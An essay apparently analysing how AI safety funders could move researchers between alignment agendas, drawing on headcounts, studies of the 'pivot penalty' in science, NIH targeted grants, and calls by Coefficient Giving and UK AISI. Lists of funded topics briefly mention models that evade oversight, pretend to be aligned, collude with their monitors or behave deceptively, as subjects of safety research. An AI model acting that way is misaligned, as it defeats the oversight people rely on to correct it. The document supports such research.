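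### What governance work needs

The interviewees told MATS Research that many technically strong candidates for governance jobs don't know which government agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make policy. Candidates can learn some of this from books, but people pick up much of the rest by doing the work, including when to raise an issue, whom to approach in each party and how to get a decision through a bureaucracy.

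Temperament also matters in policy work. People who do well in it can work with those who disagree with them, settle for part of what they wanted, and keep going through long, frustrating processes. MATS Research's interviewees thought these traits separate people who succeed from equally analytical people who struggle.

In 2024, several interviewees at growing technical organisations thought that people with strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise. If so, Roy's model implies larger comparative advantages. But employers might see this pattern even if the two traits were unrelated in the wider population. If people usually get into the field by being exceptional at one or the other, people who lack vision and are poor at compromise will rarely get in, so most of the poor compromisers employers meet will have strong vision.

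### How many people work on each agenda

Published headcounts group people by organisation or agenda, not by skill. One posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2025 lists 620 full-time equivalents (FTEs) at active technical safety organisations and 489 at organisations doing governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. It classes about 12 FTEs, or 2% of the technical total, under agent foundations and theoretical research together. Interpretability had about 122, or 20%, and organisations that evaluate models had another 100.

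These figures are rough. The author found organisations using an AI search tool, then estimated their size after visiting their websites. Each organisation has only one technical category, so all 40 FTEs listed for Anthropic count as interpretability, although Arb Research names 13 safety teams there, only one of them called Interpretability. Similarly, all 50 technical FTEs at the UK's AI Security Institute count as evaluations, although some of its staff work on asymptotic guarantees. The non-technical list also has 25 FTEs for the institute under governance. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40.

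The headcount also misses people. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) estimated that his group had 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 listed, and said that many academics do safety work without calling it that. On the non-technical side, the headcount lists 25 FTEs for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there thought that only about a quarter of its work was specifically about the governance of very advanced AI.

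Even allowing for these errors, interpretability probably has far more researchers than theory. If there were twice as many theorists, and none of Anthropic's staff counted towards interpretability, there would still be more than three interpretability researchers for each theorist.

Arb Research's estimates for individual agendas show a similar gap. Arb does not classify agendas by skill, so the middle column below is a judgement based on the kind of work each involves. Sparse coding, in the second row, is an interpretability method that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

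| Agenda | Main skill | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering of networks | Experiments | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | Experiments | 50–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Experiments | 30–60 |
| Capability evaluations | Experiments | 100+ |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Proofs | 5–10 |
| Heuristic explanations | Proofs | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Proofs | 3 |
| Formal theory of corrigibility | Concepts and proofs | 1–10 |
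| Other corrigibility work | Concepts | 1–10 |

There is no estimate for agent foundations. The three agendas that depend mainly on proofs add up to at most 23 FTEs, while reverse engineering alone has at least 100. According to the review's *Methodology* page, the same person can appear under several agendas, so these totals may count some people twice. Arb Research also used only public information and spent about two hours on each entry.

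Arb Research's largest estimate is for iterative alignment, which means adjusting models' behaviour during training. It puts more than 500 FTEs, "in some sense", on this work, mainly in the teams at AI companies that prepare models for release. The headcount mostly leaves these people out, and includes only 15 technical FTEs at OpenAI. It is debatable whether they all count as alignment researchers, but including them would make theory's share even smaller.

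Figures for 2026 are even rougher. If the field grows by around 20% a year, as the *Methodology* page estimates, the headcount's 1,109 FTEs would become about 1,330 by September 2026. That is close to the disputed estimate of 1,400 from a reader of Coefficient Giving's recruitment post. Neither figure shows how many people can prove theorems or draft legislation.

The number of researchers also doesn't show how many people could do the research. There may be only 12 theorists because few people have the skills, or because few organisations will pay for theory. Employment figures alone would have made Connectors look scarce in 2024, but yams and colleagues noticed far more aspiring Connectors applying to MATS and similar programmes than employers wanted to hire. They thought that many of these applicants were not yet ready to refine their ideas or lead.

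Still, skill differences could matter much more for moving researchers into theory than for moving them out of it. If all 12 theorists moved to interpretability and did as well as the people already there, interpretability would grow by only about 10%. If they were a tenth as productive, it would grow by 1%. A funder who wants to concentrate on experiments therefore gains little by moving the theorists, whatever their skills. A funder who wanted to concentrate on theory would have ten interpretability researchers to draw on for every existing theorist, so the gain would depend heavily on how many of them could do the mathematics.

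### People who work across agendas

yams and colleagues found that researchers' abilities tend to converge with experience, and that senior people often can't be put into one type. Experienced Iterators often fit well in roles designed for Connectors. Perez, their main example of an Iterator, seems to have developed research taste by running many experiments and taking part in wider debates about safety. If this is common, skill differences constrain junior researchers more than senior ones.

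Experimenters also move easily between some agendas. Weak-to-strong generalisation, a scalable oversight agenda, uses weaker models to supervise stronger ones. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) estimates that 2 to 20 FTEs work on it, including Joshua Engels, Nora Belrose and David Baek. All three also wrote interpretability papers that Arb Research lists for the same year. Both agendas involve running experiments on language models, so the researchers' skills probably carried over almost completely. A funder could treat scalable oversight and interpretability as nearly interchangeable for people like these.

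Moving between theory and experiment is a bigger step, but some people do both. Arb Research lists Jacob Pfau under both interpretability and asymptotic guarantees. His interpretability paper, written with Geoffrey Irving, examines the prospects for automating interpretability research. Both lines of work seem to concern when people can trust a method they cannot fully check, a question someone can study with proofs or by looking closely at experimental work.

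The philosopher David Chalmers has contributed to interpretability with a paper on what it would take to read a system's internal states as beliefs and desires. The paper draws on the kind of conceptual analysis that philosophers of mind already do, so he didn't have to become an engineer to write it. An agenda that consists mostly of experiments can therefore have useful work for a philosopher, though perhaps not for many.

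Max Tegmark has moved between fields more widely than most researchers. He is a physicist who runs an interpretability group, and Arb Research also lists him under guaranteed-safe AI, which seeks mathematical guarantees about what AI systems do. In one paper, he and Subhash Kantamneni found that language models use trigonometry to do addition. That kind of research suits someone used to looking for simple mathematical structure in complicated systems. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI policy. His technical knowledge and scientific reputation probably helped him there, but they wouldn't have taught him how Congress works.

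Authorship shows that someone contributed to a paper, but not what they did. A senior physicist can work on three agendas because his students and colleagues have the skills he lacks. The author lists also include only people who succeeded, so someone who gave up after two years of trying to move from proofs to experiments would not appear on them.

Whole organisations can change direction too. The 2025 headcount lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as a technical organisation with 10 FTEs on agent foundations until 2024, and as a non-technical one with 5 FTEs in advocacy from that year. The figures don't show how many of the theorists became advocates and how many left.

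## How much does a researcher lose by changing field?

Author lists show that some alignment researchers have changed agendas, but not how much their work suffered. The best evidence on that comes from studies of other sciences, where publication records make it possible to follow millions of careers. None of these studies has separate results for alignment researchers.

In the largest, *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how far people move from their earlier work and how successful the new work is. They call a change of direction a pivot, and judge its size by the journals a paper cites. They count how often each journal appears in the reference lists of a researcher's papers from the previous three years, then do the same for the new paper. This gives two lists of numbers, r and s, and the size of the pivot is

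1 − (r · s) / (|r| × |s|).

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 1 when both lists contain the same journals in the same proportions, and 0 when they share no journals.

Suppose a researcher's earlier papers cited a statistics journal 3 times and a machine learning journal 4 times. Her new paper cites the machine learning journal 3 times and a neuroscience journal 4 times. The lists are (3, 4, 0) and (0, 3, 4). Each has length 5 and their dot product is 12, so the cosine is 12/25, or 0.48, and the pivot is 0.52. If she had cited only the neuroscience journal, the pivot would be 1.

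Hill and colleagues give three examples, all 2020 papers about COVID-19. An author who had studied a related coronavirus scored 0.18 for a paper on isolating the new one. Another, who had worked on HIV and influenza, scored 0.51 for a paper on a COVID-19 vaccine. Someone who had modelled crime scored 0.95 for a paper on forecasting the epidemic.

The crime modeller may have moved less than 0.95 implies. This author had earlier written one paper on self-exciting processes, in which each event makes further events more likely, and another on how viral processes spread through networks. Both topics are useful for modelling an epidemic. The measure detects a change of literature better than a change of skills.

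### The size of the penalty

Hill and colleagues count a paper as a hit if it is among the 5% most cited from its field and year. Across 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015, 7.4% of those with the smallest pivots were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. This penalty for larger pivots appears in 93% of the fields they studied and has grown over the past five decades.

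The loss also appears outside academic publishing. Among 1.8 million American patents, the hit rate fell from 8.0% for the smallest pivots to 3.8% for the largest. Judging by how a company's share price moved when it received a patent, patents from the largest pivots were worth 29% less than those from the smallest.

But these figures compare different people, and people who often change direction may be less successful for other reasons. A funder who wants to move a particular mathematician needs to know how her new work would compare with her old work. *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (2024), an earlier version of the study, compares each researcher's papers with the rest of that person's work. The smallest-pivot papers were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits, and the largest-pivot papers were 1.8 points less likely. The gap is 3.9 points, compared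 with 5.2 between different people.

Differences between researchers explained more of the penalty in another sample, of papers from 2005 to 2010. A full pivot was associated with a chance of a hit 7.5 percentage points lower than no pivot. When Hill and colleagues compared each researcher's papers only with one another, the drop was 4.1 points.

Their most striking estimate, that switching to a new field reduces the chance of writing a hit by about 40%, comes from the comparison between different people. They divide science into 22 broad fields, and entering a new one raises the average pivot from about 0.5 to 0.7. With the 4.1-point figure, the same move would lower a 5% chance of a hit by about 0.8 percentage points, a 16% reduction.

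Part of the penalty could come from reputation, since readers may pay less attention to an unfamiliar name. If so, the penalty should shrink when someone publishes for the same readers. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person in the same journal, the penalty was about a quarter smaller. Most of it remained, so lack of expertise seems a more likely explanation than lack of reputation. Large-pivot papers also tend to cite journals that other papers rarely cite together, and to use fewer of the familiar combinations that hits usually contain. People entering a field seem to bring new ideas but know less of what the field has already worked out.

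Even among the top 0.1% of papers by citations, small pivots are several times as common as large ones. The data therefore give funders little reason to accept a lower average in return for an occasional breakthrough by an outsider.

### Does the move cause the loss?

People choose when to change direction, which makes even comparisons within one career hard to interpret. Someone might leave a field because she has run out of ideas, in which case her next papers might have been poor even if she had stayed. Or she might leave because she has had an unusually good idea about something else, in which case the comparison would understate how much researchers ordinarily lose by moving.

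Hill and colleagues therefore looked for researchers whom outside events had pushed to change field. They took more than 13,000 retracted papers and identified people who had cited one before its retraction but had not written it. They compared these people with others who had cited different papers from the same journal and year and who published at a similar rate. After the retraction, those who had cited the retracted paper more than once increased their average pivot by 0.037 relative to the comparison group, and their hit rate fell by 0.7 points. Among all those who had cited it at least once, the changes were 0.025 and 0.4 points.

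The losses are surprisingly large for such small moves. If the move caused the whole loss, a full pivot would lower the hit rate by about 19 points, which is more than most researchers' entire hit rate. But a retraction probably also harms researchers in other ways. Someone who relied on the retracted result has lost part of what she thought she knew, so her work may suffer even if she stays on the same topic. The retractions are therefore good evidence that researchers do worse after being pushed away from their old work, but not that the distance they move explains the whole loss.

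The COVID-19 pandemic drew researchers towards a topic instead, which is closer to what a funder does by favouring one agenda. By May 2020, 4.5% of all new scientific papers were about COVID-19. The median pivot was 0.82 for these papers and 0.60 for others published that year. The papers had had little time to collect citations, so Hill and colleagues judged them by how often earlier papers in the same journals had become hits.

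On this measure, papers about COVID-19 did better than other papers with pivots of the same size, but their authors had moved so far that the penalty cancelled most of the advantage. The 45% of COVID-19 papers with the largest pivots appeared, on average, in less successful journals than papers on other subjects with pivots of median size or smaller. Larger pivots were associated with less successful journals in about 60% of fields for COVID-19 papers, compared with nearly 90% for other papers from 2020.

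### Youth, teams and funding

Hill and colleagues found a penalty for changing field even in the first three years of a career, when researchers have less invested in a specialty. The penalty grew slightly with experience in comparisons between different people. In a smaller sample comparing papers by the same person, it was largest for the youngest group, though the difference was within the margin of error.

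Other studies suggest that specialisation matters most early in a career. According to *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent*, when a biomedical researcher becomes one standard deviation more specialised, each paper receives about 25% more citations, and the benefit is smaller for experienced researchers. Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2019). The most productive scientists switched topics less than average during the first 12 years of their careers and more than average later, though this is only a correlation.

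Larger teams did not remove the penalty either. COVID-19 papers had 1.5 more authors than was typical in their fields, and their authors worked with new people unusually often. Papers with larger teams or new co-authors tended to be more successful, but within each kind of team, larger pivots were still associated with less success. A good collaborator might therefore make it worthwhile for a researcher to change field, even if she is less useful there than she was in her old one.

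The penalty also appeared whether or not a paper acknowledged a grant. But most grants pay for a specific line of work, and papers with grants tended to involve small pivots. Hill and colleagues did not separately study grants that give someone a year to learn a new subject, so the result is weak evidence about those.

### Who moves, and how long it takes

The average penalty may overstate what a field loses if the people who move are those with the least to learn. In *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape*, Gautheron (2023) studied this among 2,195 high-energy physicists. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that started work in 2010, found no particles beyond those predicted by physicists' standard theory, while astrophysical experiments opened up new questions. Gautheron compared the subjects of the physicists' papers from 2000–2009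 with those from 2015–2019.

Research on dark matter grew as people arrived from neutrino and electroweak physics, while part of string theory turned into work on black holes and related problems. Physicists tended to move to subjects where they could use what they already knew, which kept the total amount of new learning across the field fairly low.

Alignment funders could do something similar with a chain of moves between related kinds of work. A funder who wants more interpretability researchers could recruit someone who evaluates models and have a software engineer take over the evaluations. That might waste less skill than moving a mathematician straight into interpretability.

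Gautheron also found that physicists whose collaborators had varied expertise changed subject more, especially when the new area was far from the old one. Physicists with large networks or stable jobs changed less. But the study included only people who had published at least five papers in both periods, so it missed anyone who tried to change and then left. It also did not measure the quality of the new work.

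Changing field also takes time, which a hit rate doesn't measure because it counts only finished papers. In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran (2015) examined what American mathematicians did after the Soviet Union collapsed and more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated. About a third of the emigrants eventually settled in the United States. Soviet mathematics was strong in some fields and weak in others, so some Americans suddenly had many new competitors and others had almost none.

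American mathematicians tended to leave the fields that received the most newcomers. Those who changed fields took longer to produce their next paper than those who stayed with familiar subjects. The wait also grew among the mathematicians facing the most competition, perhaps because many of them were trying to move at once. If alignment works the same way, each researcher could lose more time when fifty move together than when five do.

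Experienced and highly able mathematicians were less likely to switch fields. The most able mathematicians who did switch lost less time than others, so their lower rate of switching doesn't show that they found it harder. Borjas and Doran think the most able gained the most from having Soviet colleagues nearby, and so had more reason to stay in their field.

### Does the penalty carry over to alignment?

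Hill and colleagues compare each paper with others in its own field, so their figures do not show whether the new field matters more than the old one. In the four-researcher model, the figures provide some evidence about how much a person produces on each agenda but none about v, the relative value of the agendas.

Comparing papers by the same researcher suggests that someone whose papers are hits 5% of the time would have a hit rate of about 7.1% for her smallest-pivot papers and 3.2% for her largest-pivot papers. If hit rates measured output, moving her entirely to agenda A would be worthwhile when a unit of A was worth more than about 2.2 units of B. The invented mathematician's threshold was 4.5, so concentration would be easier to justify than that example suggested.

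The real threshold could be higher, because hit rates don't account for delays like those Borjas and Doran found, or for work that never reaches a journal. Hill and colleagues followed preprints, which are papers posted online before formal publication. Nearly all the preprints with the smallest pivots became published articles, but only about two-thirds of those with the largest did within five years.

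Citations are also a poor measure of social value. Hundreds of researchers might cite an interpretability method that never makes a model safer, and almost none might cite a report that persuades a regulator to require incident reporting. Changing field could therefore reduce a researcher's useful work by more or less than it reduces their citations.

It is also unclear how long the loss lasts. After three years on interpretability, the mathematician's new papers would count as small pivots, because the earlier papers in the comparison would all be about interpretability too. The main results therefore describe only the early papers after a move. In the retraction study, hit rates were lower over four years, so the loss may not disappear quickly. If it does fade, it matters most to people who expect to have little time to benefit from the move.

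The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, published one evaluation of the 2024 version. The reviewer praised the data and the breadth of the study but thought it should have explored the benefits of pivoting further (Kao and Reinstein, 2025, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*). The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain some of the results.

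Hill and colleagues found similar penalties when they counted citations over two, five and ten years, which makes slow recognition a less likely explanation. Journal preferences cannot explain the penalty in patents. The objection about later benefits is harder to answer, because a researcher's first papers on a new agenda may be mediocre but teach her enough to do excellent work later. Hill and colleagues leave open whether someone should give up after a failed pivot or keep building expertise in the new area.

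Moving might be easier in alignment because the field is young. The penalty for changing field has grown over time, which fits the idea that older fields have more for a newcomer to learn. A capable engineer may be able to catch up on much of the research on a recent interpretability method in a few months. But some young agendas depend on old subjects. An engineer who joins the learning-theoretic agenda may have few alignment papers to read but need years to learn the mathematics first.

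Some agendas are also much closer together than others. The estimates for field switching probably overstate the loss for someone who moves from interpretability to weak-to-strong generalisation. They are more relevant to a theorist who starts drafting legislation, although they are based on people who chose to move and managed to publish.

The same measure would be hard to apply to alignment researchers. The Unjournal's reviewer questioned using journals to measure pivots. Hill and colleagues still found a penalty when they used broader field categories, but journals are an especially poor fit for computer science. Its researchers publish heavily at conferences, and databases treat each year's proceedings as a new journal, so people can appear to pivot without changing topic. The three largest of the ten fields that showed no penalty were small branches of computing, though larger computing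 fields did show one.

Alignment researchers also publish blog posts, which a database of papers would miss. In a better test, reviewers might judge researchers' work from before and after they changed agenda, without knowing who wrote it or when. The test would also have to count the people who tried to move and produced nothing.

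## How far can funders change who works on what?

Most of the people Hill and colleagues studied had chosen to move. A funder wants to know what it would take to move someone who would otherwise have stayed, and whether there is an easier way to get the work done.

A funder can pay current researchers to change topic, for instance by offering an agent foundations researcher a grant for interpretability. It can also fund different people from the existing pool without asking anyone to change topic. Or it can recruit specialists from other disciplines, such as complexity theorists, who study how much computation different problems require.

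### Paying researchers to change topic

The best evidence on how much money it takes to change what scientists work on comes from American biomedicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how scientists responded to targeted calls from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. A targeted call is a funding competition open only to proposals on topics the funder names. Each call in the study set aside roughly $2–3 million for a fairly narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children.

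Myers used scientists' funding applications to infer how much money it would take to move them to a different topic. For each funding call, he looked at how much money was on offer, how close the topic was to each scientist's earlier work, and who applied. Suppose 8% of scientists who already work on brain tumours apply for a call worth $2.5 million, but it takes a call worth $10 million to get 8% of scientists whose work is somewhat further away to apply. The funder then has to offer four times as much to make up for the extra distance. The full model also includes how many rivals each scientist expects, since a large sum that attracts many applicants may be worth less to each of them than a small sum that attracts few.

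Myers measured closeness with an algorithm that compares the topics of two texts. Leaving out some detail, a topic j adds

λ(j,a) × λ(j,b) / f(j)

to the similarity of documents a and b. Each λ reflects how heavily that document uses the topic, and f is how common the topic is across all documents. If two documents share two topics equally heavily, and one topic is a hundred times rarer, the rarer one adds a hundred times as much. Two papers about the Zika virus therefore look much more alike than two papers that merely both used mice.

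Similarity to a scientist's earlier work mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of the article, being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times as much effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile. In the article's online appendix, Myers estimates that getting a scientist to move one standard deviation further from their earlier work takes a fourfold increase in expected funding (the money on offer multiplied by the chance of getting it).

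One standard deviation is a small move, and a virologist who made it would still be a virologist. The appendix gives the example of one who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Her next project might be a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, which is one standard deviation closer than average to her previous work, or a new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses, which is one standard deviation further than average.

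In a post for a London School of Economics blog, Myers also estimates that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million before making a 30% change in direction, much more than the NIH awards under any of its common types of grant. Yet changes of that size are common in his data. Many scientists evidently make them for other reasons, perhaps because they have a new idea or a new collaborator, and the $4 million is what it would cost a funder to get a scientist to make one on request.

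The published article is more favourable to targeted calls than an earlier draft. The draft's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), says the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research looked quite similar. The final abstract says the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue these grants. Part of what the NIH gets for its money is a better set of applicants, which is closer to selecting different scientists than to persuading scientists to change topic. This doesn't mean that scientists become more productive when they change topic.

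Myers also checked whether winning a grant changed what scientists did. He compared people who had submitted equally good proposals but had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

An alignment foundation might have to pay less than NIH to get researchers to switch topics, because a theorist who takes up interpretability mainly needs time and computing power, while a single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000. NIH staff told Myers that they used targeted calls to fill gaps where the agency had no active grants. If scientists had been avoiding those subjects, part of the price may reflect their dislike of the subjects rather than the distance from their previous work. Dislike might matter even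 more in alignment, since researchers who think an agenda is hopeless might refuse to work on it for any amount a foundation would pay.

A funder that expects the most important work to happen within five years should worry less about the effect fading, because a temporary change of direction would last long enough. But it should worry more about the output lost just after a move.

Myers was surprised that funders almost never pay scientists simply to change their laboratory's focus. He knew of no grant for this purpose, since funders almost always expect new findings for their money. Alignment has something closer to such a grant. Coefficient Giving accepts applications all year for career development and transition grants, according to Ohio State University's *Event Recap* (2026). These are for individuals pursuing careers in AI safety, so they probably do more to bring people into the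 field than to move them between its agendas.

Researchers who win targeted grants may not end up doing the work they proposed. Coburn's *Why researchers change direction*, based on interviews with 21 biomedical researchers, finds that projects often change course between the award of a grant and publication. Failed experiments or lucky discoveries redirected some projects, and several interviewees mentioned institutions moving malaria researchers onto COVID-19. One compared funders to trains, which can only reach a set destination, and jeeps, which can explore. Coburn thinks funders who want to set a direction will probably have to do more than target money at a problem, such as support collaborations or offer researchers longer-term stability. Twenty-one interviews cannot show how common these changes are, but they give funders a reason to compare the finished work with the proposal.

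### Funding different people

If somebody in the field already wants to do the work, the funder doesn't have to persuade anyone to switch. A targeted call is one way to find such people. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, ran its largest known call of this kind in early 2025. It expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough (Open Philanthropy, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, 2025). An earlier call had led to awards of about $14.5 million in April 2022 (Open Philanthropy, *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*).

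The 2025 sum was large for the field. The Transformer news article *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy funded around $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in all of 2024.

The call listed 21 research areas and marked some of them as favourites or as areas with a high bar.

| Priority | Areas | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | 8 | Testing safeguards against models that try to evade oversight; experiments on models that only pretend to be aligned |
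| Unmarked | 10 | Using probes to monitor models; benchmarks for interpretability; theory of how models generalise |
| High bar | 3 | More transparent kinds of model; conceptual work on AI risk; entirely new agendas for aligning superintelligence |

Seven of the call's eight favoured areas consist mainly of experiments. The eighth is close to ARC's work on estimating rare misbehaviour from a network's internals. Conceptual work and new agendas, which might suit a philosopher or an aspiring Connector, had to meet a higher standard. The call therefore mostly offered money for skills that were already common in the field.

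Open Philanthropy said its list of research areas was biased towards work its grant evaluators knew, and it didn't claim that these areas were the most important. Grantmakers have specialised skills too, and a foundation with no one who can assess a proof may fund less mathematical research. This could explain some of the field's concentration on experiments.

The call invited newcomers as well as experts, and Open Philanthropy said it had seen many researchers switch into safety and produce impactful work. The first application step took only 300 words, and people could apply without being sure they would accept a grant. For example, someone considering a job in industry could also ask for money to start a university laboratory. Making it easy to apply was a sensible way to learn about demand, which was one of the call's purposes, but it also means that the number of applications would overstate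 how many people were ready to move.

Universities have announced individual awards from Coefficient Giving, though these may not have come from the 2025 call. University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) reports $412,500 over two years for work on making AI agents safer. Ohio State University says its staff have received more than $800,000 for work on several subjects, including how models might collude with the systems that monitor them. Both sums are far below $4 million, so if the NIH price applied to computer science, they would persuade few people to move far. Either the recipients' earlier work was already close to these subjects or computer scientists are cheaper to move than biologists, but the sums alone aren't enough to tell which.

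Other funders now run similar competitions. In spring 2026, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences offered up to $5 million or more for research on understanding and controlling the risks of advanced AI, and between $300,000 and $1 million for methods to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models. Coefficient Giving has also started to look for people who can run whole organisations. Its *Project Tailwind*, from September 2026, is a call for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives.

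A funder can move much faster when it already knows whom it wants to fund. Resolution, a nonprofit that combines theory and experiments to look for principled reasons to trust AI systems, started in June 2026. By July it had a $160 million commitment from Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive called it the funder's biggest technical safety grant yet, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the process took six weeks from the first conversation. In August, the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Thread 445* reported that Resolution had nearly 30 staff.

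Resolution's founding team came from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and from Timaeus, a group that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to alignment. They were already working on alignment, so the field did not gain 30 new researchers. The grant gives them more computing power, better pay and close contact with one another, which may make them more productive. Still, some of their work at Resolution will replace work they would have done elsewhere.

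In its launch announcement, Resolution acknowledges that a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams already limits how much money the field can use, and that its own recruitment of such researchers may make the shortage worse. It does not currently plan to hire researchers who still need substantial mentoring. The grant's terms allow for the possibility that money won't attract enough staff. Resolution is certain to receive $108 million, while the other $52 million depends on its success in hiring and its need for computing power.

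Resolution is also a clear example of how the supply of researchers can force diversity. It has $160 million but can't simply choose a portfolio and fill the posts. It wants to cover several areas, possibly including scalable oversight, learning theory and game theory, and says its final portfolio will depend on which research directors join. If an excellent game theorist accepts and an excellent learning theorist declines, the organisation will do more game theory, even if its founders would have preferred more learning theory.

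### Recruiting from other disciplines

UK AISI's Alignment Project tried to draw on a much larger pool of researchers. *The Alignment Project*, the official notice on the British government's grants website, says that solving the alignment problem will require researchers from many fields "who may have never considered this topic before". The first round opened on 30 July 2025 and closed on 10 September, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*.

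According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the programme received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or at most 7.5% of applications. The programme started with just over £15 million, and new partners had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, by the time AISI announced the awards in February 2026. That averages about £450,000 per project, within a range of £50,000 to £1 million.

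Recruiting a specialist can be much cheaper than retraining one if somebody puts an alignment problem into terms the specialist already uses. A complexity theorist, for example, may know nothing about training language models but still be able to work out how much computing power an honest model needs to win a debate. Resolution says that research on heuristic arguments (which the Shallow Review calls heuristic explanations) has also produced conjectures that people from other parts of complexity theory might resolve. A theorist who takes on one of these can use her existing skills immediately, so in the four-researcher model, translating the problem raises her output on A without any retraining.

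Someone has to translate between alignment and the fields that outside researchers come from. UK AISI assigned each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, and *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set aside four weeks for the two to work on the full proposal together. AISI also offered the winners an alignment expert to discuss ideas with throughout the project. The number of outsiders the field can use may therefore depend on how many people understand both alignment and the outsiders' own fields well enough to help them.

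AISI says the funded projects cover mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. In one project, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who study how rules, incentives and information affect behaviour, will work with colleagues to model how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time and what trade-offs this creates. They will also study how much an AI system should remember. Developers can design a system to forget something, which gives them a way to shape its behaviour that economists don't have when they design rules for people.

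Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist, and Surya Ganguli are working at Stanford on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions today's optimisers will reach. Silverstein and her colleague G. Bruno De Luca had developed an optimiser designed to behave according to a known probability distribution. Silverstein and Ganguli's project will test it on larger models and study whether its predictability can help researchers steer training towards more aligned solutions.

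The third project, Scientist AI, belongs to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and LawZero trains the checker to act as little as possible like an agent with goals of its own. Bengio, who sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, was already in the field, so his project adds to the work of existing researchers. The economists, by contrast, fit the programme's stated aim of bringing in other disciplines.

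It is too early to judge the research, since AISI announced the awards only eight months ago. It is also unclear what the recipients will do when their grants run out. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round for summer 2026. The programme's website, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, now says that AISI is unlikely to run a similar programme this year but expects to offer other academic grants. Members of the team that ran the Alignment Project have left to found Resolution. Their departures may be connected to the change of plan, but that is a guess.

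An economist who had hoped to apply for a second grant may now find it easier to return to economics. The fading effects that Myers found at the NIH suggest that many recipients would. A permanent organisation might keep them longer. Researchers from cryptography and other fields founded and lead a new nonprofit, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI). They want to approach AI safety as cryptographers approached security, by turning vague aims into precise definitions and then either building something that provably meets a definition or proving that nothing can.

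Specialists who run their own institute don't have to wait for others to translate problems for them, but they might choose problems that suit their tools over problems that matter for alignment. Resolution points out that research takes more than proving clearly stated theorems, and that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. People learn to choose them well through long experience and close mentoring. Cryptographers have plenty of experience in choosing definitions, but that may not help them judge which properties of an AI system are worth defining.

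Daniel Murfet, one of Resolution's founders, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, which shows that a mathematician can move fully into alignment research. Very few people would accept that much risk, and his new agenda still depends heavily on mathematics. His example is encouraging for funders who want more theorists, but it provides little evidence about whether mathematicians could become good experimenters.

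### New work or a new label?

A call for alignment proposals gives researchers a reason to describe their existing work as alignment. UK AISI encouraged people to apply if they saw "connections between your research and these challenges". This wording is a good way to reach a complexity theorist who has never heard of debate as an alignment method, but it also encourages researchers to add a paragraph about AI to a proposal they have already written.

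Funders can't avoid this problem just by asking for projects close to applicants' expertise, because applicants are most likely to have planned those already. Suppose an economist could produce 6 units of useful alignment work by extending her current research, but would have produced 5 of them without the grant. The grant adds only 1 unit. A less familiar project might yield just 3 units because she has more to learn, but the grant adds all 3 if she would never have started the project otherwise and it displaces nothing that matters to alignment. In that case the grant adds more by funding the less familiar project, even though comparative advantage favours the familiar one.

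Existing research relabelled as alignment work can still be worth funding. If an alignment agenda needs the research a mathematician already does, a grant that lets her hire two students could double that research without changing its subject. The grant is wasted if the work would have gone ahead at the same speed without it.

Software that compares the topics of a researcher's new and old papers can register a change in her work when only her vocabulary has changed. If she fills an abstract with phrases such as "misaligned AI", the new paper will look closer to the funder's call and further from her earlier work even if the theorem is the same. Some of the shift that Myers found among NIH winners could be a change of vocabulary, since winners have more reason than losers to use the call's terms. A better test would have independent reviewers read only the methods and results, with any mention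 of alignment removed, and judge whether the researcher had done anything they would not have expected from her earlier papers.

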